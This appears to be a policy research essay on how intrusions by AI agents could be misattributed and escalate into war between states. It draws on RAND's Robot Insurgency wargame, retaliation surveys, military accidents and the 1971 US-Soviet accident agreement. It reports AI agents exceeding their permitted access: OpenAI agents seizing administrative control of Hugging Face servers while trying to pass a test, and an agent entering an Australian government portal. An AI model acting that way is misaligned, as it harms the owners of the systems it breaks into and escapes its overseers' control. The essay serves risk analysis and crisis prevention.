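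The events of 2026 make it easier to believe that an intrusion came from a runaway test, because OpenAI has admitted to two such intrusions, one against an American company and one against an ally, and had nothing to gain by inventing them. But an intelligence service could now cite the same cases to pass off its own intrusion as a runaway test. Beijing would therefore need evidence that only an innocent government could provide, and it is hard to say what would count.

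OpenAI and Hugging Face settled their case by comparing stolen keys. That method would be hard to use if the victim were a Chinese ministry, which would have to tell an American company which of its keys the intruder had taken and what the ministry's investigators had seen. During a crisis, the ministry's security officials would probably refuse, because this would show a suspect how well they had detected the attack.

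A message from OpenAI could fail too. The email to Services Australia sat unread for a day and a half and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, even though it was in English and came from a well-known company in a friendly country. To officials in Beijing, an unexpected email from an American company about a flaw in a government server might look like a second attack. A channel between the two governments would avoid this problem, but the US government could use it only after OpenAI had told it about the incident.

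The chain would most likely break before a strike. The agent copied some statistics and left a harmless file. Nobody died and nothing stopped working. Governments usually tolerate far more serious spying, and China would gain nothing by attacking American forces over health data that the ministry might have published anyway. China would also lose nothing by waiting, which is Schelling's condition for safety. Its officials could close the portal, as the Australians did, and take as long as they liked to investigate.

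Beijing could respond with a public accusation, sanctions on OpenAI or an intrusion of its own into an American agency. Any of these seems much more likely than an armed attack. The breach could still do harm if Chinese leaders were already unsure whether the United States was preparing to fight. Added to other evidence, an intrusion that looked hostile might persuade them to put forces on higher alert or break off talks, which would make a later, more serious incident more dangerous.

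Suppose China retaliates with a cyberattack that damages a US government network. The US government would not know that an American company's AI agent had provoked the attack, and might respond with an equal or more severe one.

How far this went would depend on when somebody found the mistake. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the great powers avoided war during the proxy conflicts of the Cold War partly because they could talk to each other and had hours to decide. In this case they would have days or weeks, which ought to be enough, but in Australia 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, so with a delay as long as the one in the Medicare case, a confrontation could be over before OpenAI discovered that it had played a part.

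All this assumes an agent that does very little damage. The Medicare agent did little largely because it was looking for statistics, which were behind what Marles described as a fence that was not particularly high. While trying to pass a test, OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face went from running commands in one small part of the system to having administrative control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. If an agent gained that kind of control over a Chinese hospital network during a crisis and put patients in danger, Beijing would be under pressure to respond within days. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own models, and it needed Hugging Face's help to do so.

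## RAND's exercise with an attack of unknown origin on Los Angeles

In spring 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the RAND Corporation began asking American officials and analysts how they would respond to a much deadlier incident. In its exercise, called Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, China is one of the suspects, and the president's advisers have to recommend a response before anyone knows who is responsible. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the results.

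The exercise belonged to a series about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could perform every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the series, wrote that its goal was preparedness rather than prediction. He counted 52 sessions with nine scenarios up to October 2025.

### The players

Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the US president's most senior security advisers agree on what to recommend. A facilitator played the national security adviser and led the discussion. An expert briefed the players on the attack, and they debated courses of action that the organisers had drafted. Notetakers recorded the discussion, but RAND published no votes. It mostly reported how many of the four sessions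 each subject came up in.

| Players | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two thirds of the players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials, and nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts. The officials included former deputy secretaries, and in two groups some of them played posts they knew at first hand. RAND did not report whether the officials reacted differently from the analysts, which would have been useful to know because only officials would be in the room in a real crisis.

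### The first meeting, with the attacker unknown

The scenario is set in late 2025 or early 2026. Someone or something has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. The attacks have killed people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the United States, and American intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. The agencies cannot tell the committee who is responsible.

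All four groups discussed who was most likely behind the attack. The main suspects were China, terrorists and a rogue AI agent, meaning one that nobody controls. The players wanted very different responses depending on who was responsible.

| Suspect | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
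| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

The players considered these responses mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly rush forces to the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while asking China to cooperate closely against an AI agent.

It is unclear whether anyone wanted to act against China before the attacker was known. Smith and colleagues describe the assertive response only as what the players would do if China was responsible, and don't say how many players, if any, were ready to act without proof. But the organisers' summary of the first meeting includes military options against "implicated state actors", so force was at least a possibility. Players were less patient in a different war game about a blackout, where some wanted to "jump the gun" and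 blame Russia, as Harding reported in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (2025).

The players might not have stayed patient. All four groups worried about further attacks, and players said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. RAND does not specify whether "aggressive" meant military action or drastic measures at home, such as switching off large numbers of machines.

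If the United States blamed China, it could also respond without a strike, by sending forces towards Taiwan. Many officials would regard that as a precaution. But China is innocent in this scenario. It would see American forces moving towards Taiwan because of an attack it knew nothing about, and might conclude that Washington had found a pretext. In Kahn's submarine example, too, a government that has done nothing fears that the other side is about to attack it.

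The players' restraint therefore depended mostly on the first step in the chain from incident to war, which was deciding who was responsible. They had reason to hold back while they doubted that it was China, but once they believed it, they would consider the United States at war. They seem to have had few of Kahn's "stops" between blaming China and mobilising against it.

### The second meeting, with the AI agents identified

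The players meet again a week later in the scenario and learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

All four groups now said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted to have a back channel to Beijing before any such crisis, so that the two governments would already be familiar with the threat and could coordinate their response. If they had sent the navy to confront China a week earlier, they would now need help from the government they had threatened.

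All four groups also wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy. Such an attack could cause a new misunderstanding, because the agents are in computers all over the world. If the infected data centre were in China, an American attack on the AI would also be an attack on China, and Beijing might not believe that the agents were the real target.

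Players in one session pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not trust ordinary calls and messages. The players wanted secure equipment for coordinating with companies and other governments. Without it, a message from Washington might not reach Beijing, or Beijing might reasonably suspect that the agents had written it.

### Waiting for proof or acting without it

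The players in the first meeting risked a serious mistake whether they waited or acted. If China was guilty, waiting could let it do more damage or seize an advantage around Taiwan, but acting might start a war over an attack China hadn't carried out.

A simple calculation shows how sure they would need to be. Let $p$ be the probability that China is guilty. Let $D$ be the harm that acting now, instead of waiting for proof, would prevent if China is guilty, and let $W$ be the harm that acting now would cause if China is innocent. Acting now has the better expected result only if

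$$pD > (1-p)W, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If, as an illustration, acting against an innocent China would do ten times as much harm as leaving a guilty China unpunished, the players should be at least 91 per cent sure of China's guilt before they act. If they think waiting is as dangerous as a mistaken attack, 50 per cent is enough. The leaders Schelling worried about, who think it too dangerous to wait, give $D$ a very large value.

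$D$ is easy to overestimate, because it should include only the harm that acting against China would prevent. In RAND's scenario, further attacks on American cities were a real danger, but acting against China would not have stopped them because China was not launching them. Fear of the next attack is a good reason to protect power stations immediately, but a much weaker reason to confront a suspect, because confrontation helps only if the suspect is guilty and would back down.

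$W$ is also larger than it first appears, because in this scenario it includes the loss of China's help against the AI agents as well as the harm from a needless war.

Another danger is mistaking the most likely suspect for one that is probably guilty. If the committee puts the chances at 40 per cent for China, 30 for terrorists, 20 for a rogue AI agent and 10 for anyone else, China is the leading suspect but is still more likely innocent than guilty. A group that spends its meeting discussing who most likely did it, as RAND's players did, may settle on one suspect and forget how weak the case is.

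Waiting makes sense only if evidence is likely to arrive. RAND's players got a definite answer after one week, which is optimistic given that investigators took three weeks to find the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise. A real committee would not know when, or whether, an answer would come. It would have to decide every day whether to keep waiting, probably with more damage reported each time and more public pressure to act.

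The players did find measures they could take without knowing who was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. The government could better defend critical infrastructure and military communications, cut off data centres that might be infected, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These steps reduce $D$, because a guilty attacker can do less damage while investigators work. Halving $D$ in the example above would raise the required certainty from 91 to 95 per cent, so the players would accept about a 5 per cent risk of acting against an innocent country instead of 9 per cent.

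The United States might regret some of these measures more than their name suggests. Protecting military command systems is sensible whoever the attacker is, but a government preparing for war would also do it. Chinese analysts might have trouble telling precaution from preparation for war unless US officials explained what they were doing.

It would also have been useful to call Beijing during the first meeting and ask whether China had suffered the same attacks. American intelligence was reporting similar ones worldwide, but RAND records no proposal to ask at that stage. China's word alone would have meant little, but Beijing might have had technical evidence that American investigators could compare with their own, as OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen keys. The players were probably right that Washington could not both mobilise and cooperate closely with Beijing, but it could have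 asked this question and still prepared for the possibility that China was lying.

### The preparations the players asked for

Smith and colleagues list three main priorities from the four sessions: a way to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, infrastructure that can survive an attack, and a response plan written before the crisis. Players also made several narrower requests. The last column of the table shows how each of the most relevant ones would affect the choice between waiting and acting.

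| Preparation | What the players wanted | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid analysis | A way to find out who made or owns an AI agent and whether an attack was deliberate | Evidence arrives sooner |
| Backup systems | Replacements for critical systems in areas such as finance, food and health care | Further attacks do less damage |
| Targeted shutdown | A way to switch off the most dangerous machines without switching off everything | Further attacks do less damage |
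| Deterrence options | Ways to discourage China and others from exploiting the crisis | Waiting gives rivals less of an opening |
| Back channel to China | Contacts that already work when the crisis begins | The two governments can cooperate sooner |

Rapid analysis would probably help most with misattribution. The players wanted to know where an agent came from and whether the attack was an accident, which are different problems, as the OpenAI cases show. Many players noted that most people with the necessary AI expertise work for private companies, so the government might need their help. It would also need information from the owners of the affected networks. Quick attribution therefore depends partly on whether companies cooperate, and one of them might be responsible for the agent.

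A targeted shutdown would be hard to carry out. Players in all four sessions doubted that the government could shut down machines on a large scale. They also did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many of the robots might be imports, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate too. If some of those manufacturers were Chinese, a hasty accusation against Beijing could make even this defensive measure harder.

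Two groups also discussed how the public would react. They worried about panic and disagreed about whether civilians should help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. RAND does not mention any discussion of public demands for revenge, though these could give a president a strong reason to act before the evidence had been gathered.

The Robot Insurgency exercise did not test any of these preparations. Players asked for tools they did not have, but RAND did not give those tools to another group to see whether its decisions improved. RAND said it might do this in future runs, for example by letting players attribute the attack quickly. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, also urged governments to establish a framework for decisions before AI-run attacks become common. The advice is reasonable, but it also comes from RAND, so it is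 not strong independent support. Many players doubted that anything would work well once a rogue AI agent had spread as far as the one in the scenario.

### How the design affected the results

RAND's most prominent finding is that the players cared a great deal about attribution. This was almost inevitable, because the organisers withheld the attacker's identity and then invited the players to consider who was responsible. Some designers avoid the subject for this reason. An article in The Cipher Brief on running cyber war games calls attribution one of the easiest ways to distract players from choosing a response. The more informative finding is that the responses were incompatible, with China as the enemy in one and an essential partner in another, because nothing in the organisers' questions required this.

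The players also had more reason to suspect an AI agent than real officials would, because they had come to an exercise about advanced AI and the situation in the first meeting already included possible shutdowns to contain AI agents. A real committee might not take a rogue AI agent seriously as a suspect, especially if the country was already in a crisis with China, so the exercise may understate how readily leaders would blame a rival. The incidents of 2026 have probably made officials more likely to consider a rogue agent.

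In the second meeting, the organisers announced that nobody controlled the agents, and the players could treat this as a fact because it was part of the scenario. In a real crisis it would be an intelligence assessment, and the hardest part to prove would be that no government had sent the agents. Some advisers would surely suspect that China had released them and was pretending to have lost control. The exercise did not examine how a government might come to believe that nobody controlled the agents.

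Nobody played China as a live opponent. If the players had recommended sending ships to the Taiwan Strait, no one would have sent Chinese ships to meet them, and the second meeting would apparently have begun with the same announcement. The four sessions therefore provide no evidence about the last step toward war, when the accused state answers with force. Other designers have tried to provide an opponent that responds. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a July 2026 game in which members of Congress played against an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine. Such an agent can respond to the players' moves, but its responses are only as realistic as its training material.

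The officials were American, and everyone played an American role. Chinese officials facing a similar attack might suspect different culprits, or trust a call from Washington less than the Americans hoped. RAND later held three sessions in Europe on a related problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes their scenario, in which criminals misuse an AI model, so the sessions do not show how Europeans would treat a suspected rival state.

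The number of deaths also mattered, and RAND used only one figure, 26. The Cipher Brief warns that players will go to war if the attack is catastrophic enough and may do nothing if it is minor. Twenty-six deaths is probably a good choice between those extremes, but the exercise does not show whether the players would have waited after 2,600.

### Options and probabilities

Four sessions are too few to estimate how often a real committee would make a particular choice. The fifty players are not fifty independent observations, because people in the same room influence one another and make one joint recommendation. If 53 per cent of all such groups would recommend force against China in the first meeting, for example, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of four groups did so. That calculation assumes that RAND's groups are a random sample of real committees, which they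 are not, since most of the players were analysts. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* similarly warned that games are "a moment in time with a small sample of the population".

Running more sessions would not show how likely such an attack is, because the designers had a rogue AI agent attack Los Angeles in every session. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, criticises treating such scenarios as evidence of a threat. He recalls a RAND exercise of the 1990s, using the same "Day After" format, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its neighbours. In the real war with Iran in 2026, he writes, cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Lawson mainly criticises AI companies that rehearse disasters to influence Congress, and he accepts that planning for emergencies is useful, but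 his example shows that a plausible scenario can be a poor forecast.

A small exercise can be good evidence about the options for responding to an attack, because one session can reveal a missing plan or a conflict between two responses. Robot Insurgency showed that experienced people could want to confront China in one version of events and need its help in another, without knowing which version was true. That would be worth knowing even if the attack were very unlikely.

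RAND has since run hundreds of games in the series, according to its page on the "Day After" AGI games. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover 26 games about economic and social disruption rather than attacks of unknown origin. To measure how much doubt about the attacker's identity restrains leaders, researchers would need to give many similar groups the same attack, vary only how certain the evidence is, and compare what the groups decide.

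## Experiments on whether doubt about the attacker holds back retaliation

Unlike RAND, other researchers have varied the weapon, the suspect or the strength of the evidence and compared people's answers. Most questioned members of the public or trainee officers, who are easier to recruit in large numbers than a president's advisers.

### Public support for hitting back

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) asked Americans about attacks that did the same damage by different means. Respondents supported retaliation less after a cyberattack than after a physical one, according to Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023). Researchers call this difference a firebreak, because it may keep a conflict that starts on computers from escalating to bombing. In what appears to be an earlier presentation of the same survey, Schneider (2018) compared support for air strikes in response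 to nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, which combined three weapons (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with three results (economic damage, deaths and nuclear fallout).

AI agents act mostly through computers, so a firebreak between cyberattacks and military force would make a strike less likely after many AI incidents. Schneider went further and wrote that cyberattacks "aren't unusually escalatory" (quoted in Marks (2019), *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*). But none of the nine versions of the experiment varied how sure the government was about who had attacked it.

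Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, varied how certain the attacker's identity was. They showed 2,025 Americans pairs of imaginary cyberattacks and asked whether to retaliate and against whom. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70 per cent certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40 per cent certain that Britain was responsible for the other. The proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation varied too. Support fell as certainty fell, and the public needed about 60 per cent certainty before it would back a response, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024).

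Sixty per cent is a low threshold, since it allows a two in five chance of punishing an innocent country. It implies, under the formula $p > W/(W+D)$ from the RAND discussion, that a mistaken response does only one and a half times as much harm as letting a guilty country go unpunished. That would be reckless for an air strike, but the figure also covers sanctions and diplomatic protests. Jardine and Porter's earlier experiment, *Pick Your Poison*, found that doubt reduced support for the more severe kinds of retaliation, so the threshold for using force is probably higher.

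How certain respondents needed to be before retaliating also depended on the suspect. At 50 per cent certainty, they leaned more towards retaliating against China than against Britain. This may be partly sensible, because wrongly punishing an ally does more damage. But an intelligence agency that puts the chance at 50 per cent has presumably already considered China's long record of hacking. A citizen or president who then adds more suspicion because the suspect is China counts that record twice.

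These surveys disagree about how much the damage matters. Kreps and Das (2017) found that American casualties greatly increased support for retaliatory air strikes. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack, and concluded that the certainty and timing of the attribution mattered most. Kreps and Das also found that support rose when both American parties accepted the attribution, though by less than when there were casualties. Agreement between the parties is weak evidence of guilt if both rely on the same source, as American politicians did when they accepted Anthropic's accusation against China.

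### Cadets and an attack with no named sponsor

In all these surveys, respondents are told whom to suspect. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, left some subjects to guess. They gave 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a short account of an attack on American forces in Somalia that caused four military and eight civilian casualties. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor. Each cadet then chose one of eight responses, ranging from doing nothing to physically attacking a state.

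Of the 245 cadets who read about the group with no stated sponsor, 58 per cent guessed that a state was behind it. Forty-four named Iran, 29 China, 20 Russia and 9 Somalia. The account gave them almost no evidence except that the group had crossed the border. The researchers had asked cadets for their opinion of Iran beforehand, which may have put it in their minds, but that does not explain why others named China and Russia. With so little evidence, these cadets seem to have guessed their country's usual rivals.

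Yet very few of them wanted to act on this mistaken guess. Only 8 per cent chose to retaliate against the state they suspected, while 72 per cent chose to retaliate against the insurgents. Cadets were also less willing to attack a state known to have sponsored an attack than one that had carried it out. When the Iranian army was the attacker, 27 per cent wanted a physical attack on Iran, compared with 7 per cent when the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran.

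This is reassuring, but the cadets could retaliate against the insurgents instead of a state. One cadet reasoned that destroying the insurgents would confine the conflict to them and the United States. After an attack by a stray AI agent, a government could shut down the servers the agent had rented, but if it wanted to punish somebody, the suspected state might be the only target available.

Sukin and Hedgecock's main conclusion is that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but milder. About 41 per cent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5 per cent after an armed one. The researchers counted a response as escalation if a cadet answered a cyberattack with physical force, or answered an insurgent attack by attacking the insurgents' sponsor. This definition leaves more ways to escalate from a cyberattack, so some difference would appear even if the cadets chose at random. After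 attacks by the Iranian-sponsored group, the gap in escalation between cyber and armed attacks was 45 percentage points, of which random choice would explain only 14. About a third of cadets answered a cyberattack with physical force, which is evidence against a firebreak between the two.

### Teams in simulated crises

Players in a team wargame can debate what to do, unlike a cadet answering a questionnaire. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 people play a crisis in 115 teams, at places that included military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had seized part of its territory. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

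The researchers varied only whether a team had a way to disable the enemy's nuclear command system and whether it learned that the enemy could disable its own. Some teams were in both situations and some in neither. If fear and uncertainty drive leaders to strike first, the teams with a vulnerable system and no way to disable the enemy's should have been the most likely to do so.

| Team's cyber position | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
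|---|---|---|
| Can disable the enemy's system, own system safe | 41% | 21% |
| Can disable the enemy's system, own system vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Own system vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The vulnerable teams without a weapon against the enemy's system were among the most restrained. Many players said they held back because they doubted that their own nuclear forces would work. Every team that used nuclear weapons had a way to disable the enemy's system, which suggests that confidence was a greater danger than fear. The numbers are small, however, and if the groups were about equal in size, 21 per cent is only about six teams.

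This doubt was about a team's own equipment. Everyone knew who the enemy was, so the game is only indirect evidence about misattribution. The game also had no live opponent, and the second scenario began the same way regardless of what a team had done in the first.

However, some vulnerable teams took a precaution that matters a great deal for a catalytic war. To protect their ability to retaliate, they automated the launch of nuclear weapons or authorized lower commanders to order it. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. If an outsider or a stray AI agent had disabled that system, the commanders would have had orders to launch and perhaps no way to ask the capital who was responsible. Doubt made the team cautious at first, but its precaution removed the time to investigate, which Schelling thought essential.

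Doubt about the attacker was central to Harding's CSIS games, published in 2025. Experts from government, industry and research organisations played members of an American cabinet after a deadly cyberattack on the United States. Each of the three games had a different suspect.

| Suspect | What the attack did | Confidence in the attribution | Uses of the word "kinetic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Blackout in winter, a few indirect deaths | Very low | 2 |
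| China | Thousands poisoned by a water plant, some deaths | Low | 6 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam breached, thousands of deaths | High | 20 |

"Kinetic" is military jargon for physical force, so the last column roughly measures how much the players talked about force. Harding reports that greater doubt about whether a government was responsible made responses slower and more tentative. One player wanted to "hurry up and wait", stalling for evidence while still doing something forceful. In the Iran game, the players moved immediately to attack.

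The comparison cannot show how much of this was due to doubt. The Iran game had the most certain attribution, but it also had by far the most deaths and the weakest opponent, and any of these would make force more attractive. Harding acknowledges this and wants more games that test the three factors separately.

The China game is more worrying, because China had begun a quarantine of Taiwan and this seemed to make the players question less who had poisoned the water in Chicago. They mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago 11 times. One player still warned that China might not be behind the attack and that a response would be premature, but another was ready to call it an act of war, especially given what was happening around Taiwan. Pentagon officials had similarly suspected Iraq during Solar Sunrise because of the crisis over weapons inspections. In the game, however, the scenario's designers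 had made China guilty, so the players who set their doubts aside were right to suspect it.

In the game that CSIS held with members of Congress in July 2026, the lawmakers knew that the AI agent on the other side was playing Beijing, so the game did not test attribution. They could be unsure only of its purpose, because disrupting a port for a few days might be a signal, a preparation for war or the start of one. CSIS concluded that China would benefit from the time Washington spent working this out. That may be true, but in a real crisis, a leader who believes that delay helps China would find it harder to wait for an investigation, even if China were innocent.

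### Whether it matters that nobody meant it

None of these experiments told participants that the damage might be an accident, or that an AI system had acted without orders. The closest evidence is about an attacker's reasons. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* reports that in a survey experiment by Leal and Musgrave, the reason given for a cyberattack mattered less to Americans than the attack itself. Most of Harding's players also said that intent did not matter, and one explained that the government had to deal with results.

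In both cases somebody had attacked deliberately and only the motive was in doubt, so the results, though discouraging, may not apply to a state trying to explain that its AI agent malfunctioned. A person who would punish a saboteur whatever his motive might still forgive an accident. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same blackout to several groups, give each group a different cause (a military order, a human mistake or a runaway AI agent), and vary how quickly the accused government admitted it.

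### Military accidents that did not lead to war

Until someone runs that experiment, real accidents are the best evidence. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, but they note that unintended acts have sometimes made a crisis or a war worse. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and admitted it two days later. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate.

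An explosion in Poland in November 2022 looks even more like an accidental version of a catalytic war. On a day of heavy Russian strikes on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in a Polish village. Early reports blamed Russia, which would have meant a nuclear power had hit a NATO member. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders were saying it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. They had waited for the evidence even though Russia was the obvious suspect and was fighting a war in a neighbouring country.

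These cases count against the chain from accident to war because each gave a government reason to suspect a rival, yet none led to a strike. If frightened leaders usually turned accidents into wars, the long confrontation between Washington and Moscow should have produced at least one such war.

Older cases, however, show that a mistaken accusation can lead to a strike. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour during a dispute with Spain over Cuba. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. A later American investigation concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship. In August 1964 the United States bombed North Vietnam after a reported attack on its destroyers that almost certainly never happened. The United States was already close to fighting in both cases, so these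 errors may only have made the wars start sooner.

A record without war is also weaker evidence about crises than about quiet times. Suppose, for illustration, that there had been 100 serious accidents between rivals and no war. If each accident had carried more than a 3 per cent risk of war, the chance of no war would have been less than one in twenty. If only ten of the accidents happened during an acute crisis, the same reasoning rules out only a risk above 26 per cent for those ten. At the invented crisis risk from the first section, about one in 56, ten such accidents would pass without war five times out of six.

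AI incidents could also differ from these accidents in speed, number and how easy they are to explain. *A Stable Nuclear Future* warns that the need to fight at machine speed could increase unintended escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that haste makes leaders rely on snap judgements, and gives an example of the trust in automation that worried Johnson. In 2003, operators of Patriot air-defence missiles fired on friendly aircraft because they believed their system's false identification. The essay also gives reasons for optimism, such as that better software could detect a launch sooner and leave more time to think. Most AI incidents so far have not forced anyone to decide in minutes. The danger from speed is greatest where the victim's own defences respond automatically.

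A single stray missile looks like an accident partly because a real attack would probably involve more than one. An AI agent can run in hundreds of copies, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, which looks like a campaign. More incidents also mean more chances for one to lead to an exchange of blows. If the risk per incident in calm times were one in 10,000, an invented figure, a thousand incidents a year would carry an annual risk of almost 10 per cent. The risk per incident might fall, though, if governments came to expect runaway agents the way network administrators expect amateur hackers.

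The biggest difference is probably how soon someone can explain the incident. India knew that it had fired a missile, and investigators in Poland had wreckage and radar tracks. OpenAI did not know for up to 54 days that its agent had been inside an Australian government system. In most recorded accidents, somebody could soon say what had happened, so they offer little reassurance about an incident that nobody can explain for weeks.

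### Caution and suspicion

Much of the research supports the view that doubt about the attacker restrains retaliation. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that studies using real incidents, surveys and simulations have found little link between cyberattacks and escalation, in peacetime or in war. It still warns that a state in a crisis could mistake spying for preparation for an attack and strike first. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) similarly treats this lack of escalation as dependent on circumstances, and explores how the same cyber capabilities could come to make war more likely.

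There is a plausible psychological reason to expect leaders to blame a familiar enemy when they don't know who attacked them. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, argue that the victims of an unclaimed attack tend to be angry, and that anger makes people want someone to blame and feel sure who did it on thin evidence, while outsiders with the same information stay calmer and less certain. Their experiment, in which 402 people read about a terrorist attack, supported the argument. They also cite a study in which mock jurors who saw gruesome photographs were more likely to convict and more confident that the evidence was sufficient. An angry government might therefore feel certain of a rival's guilt when allies with the same evidence do not.

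The evidence on each side comes from different conditions.

| Evidence | Who decided | Conditions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jardine, Porter and Shandler | American public | Calm, with a stated percentage of certainty | Doubt reduced support, less so for China |
| Sukin and Hedgecock | Cadets | Small attack, with insurgents as another target | Most guessed a state, few would attack it |
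| Schneider and colleagues | Mixed teams | Severe crisis with a known enemy | Doubt about their own weapons restrained teams |
| Harding | Policy experts | Three crises with different suspects and death tolls | Doubt slowed responses, less so over Taiwan |
| Pischedda and colleagues | Survey respondents | Unclaimed terrorist attack | Anger encouraged confident blame |
| Military accidents | Real governments | Mostly outside acute crises, with quick explanations | Tension, and very rarely a strike |

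The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different steps. Survey respondents learn how certain the government is and then say whether they want to strike. Anger and rivalry act earlier, by changing how certain people feel. Leaders who know they are unsure probably do hold back, but in a crisis, when that restraint is needed most, they may feel sure before the evidence justifies it.

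No experiment has tested this on real officials during a confrontation between nuclear powers, and there is little historical evidence. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* noted that there was no experience of cyber operations in a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and argued that academic research gave no basis for confidence that they would be harmless. The accident in Poland is some evidence that governments can stay patient under pressure, though NATO had to wait only about a day.

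The public in Jardine, Porter and Shandler's survey were given a numerical probability that the suspected state was responsible, which Harding's players often lacked. It is harder to forget that China may be innocent when the briefing puts the chance that it was responsible at 60 per cent. Intelligence agencies could give leaders such a figure before anyone discusses retaliation, and update it whenever the evidence changes. Leaders could still add their own suspicions, but they would at least have to explain why they were surer than their analysts.

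## The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on notifying nuclear accidents

A rival often knows whether it caused an incident and could say so, while analysts can only estimate. On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about accidents with nuclear weapons. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) has only nine articles. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where one working group dealt with nuclear incidents and another with the hotline between the two capitals.

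### What the two governments promised

In article 1, each government agrees to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and to improve them "as it deems necessary". This is a modest promise, because neither government can inspect the other's safeguards.

Article 2 is more demanding. It covers an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" in which a nuclear weapon might explode and which could create a risk of nuclear war. Each government must notify the other immediately, and the weapon's owner must try to disable or destroy it before it does damage. Because the article covers unexplained incidents, a government has to report one even before it knows the cause. In Kahn's example of an American submarine that fires on the United States by accident, Washington would have to tell Moscow about the missiles immediately. Moscow might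 doubt the message, but it would at least have an explanation before it saw explosions on American soil.

Article 3 also requires the two governments to tell each other when their missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when they see signs of interference with those systems or related communications, if this could lead to nuclear war between them. The provision on interference comes closest to Johnson's fear that an outsider might tamper with early warning. A government can send the notice without knowing who is interfering, but it would be admitting to its main suspect that its radars may not be working, which is a strong reason to keep quiet.

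Article 4 requires advance notice of planned missile launches that go beyond the launching country's territory toward the other country. A separate agreement in 1988 extended this to all launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, article 5 requires each government to act in a way that reduces the chance of being misread. Sending or requesting information is optional. The remaining articles make the hotline the main channel for urgent messages, provide for consultations, and keep the agreement in force indefinitely from the day it was signed.

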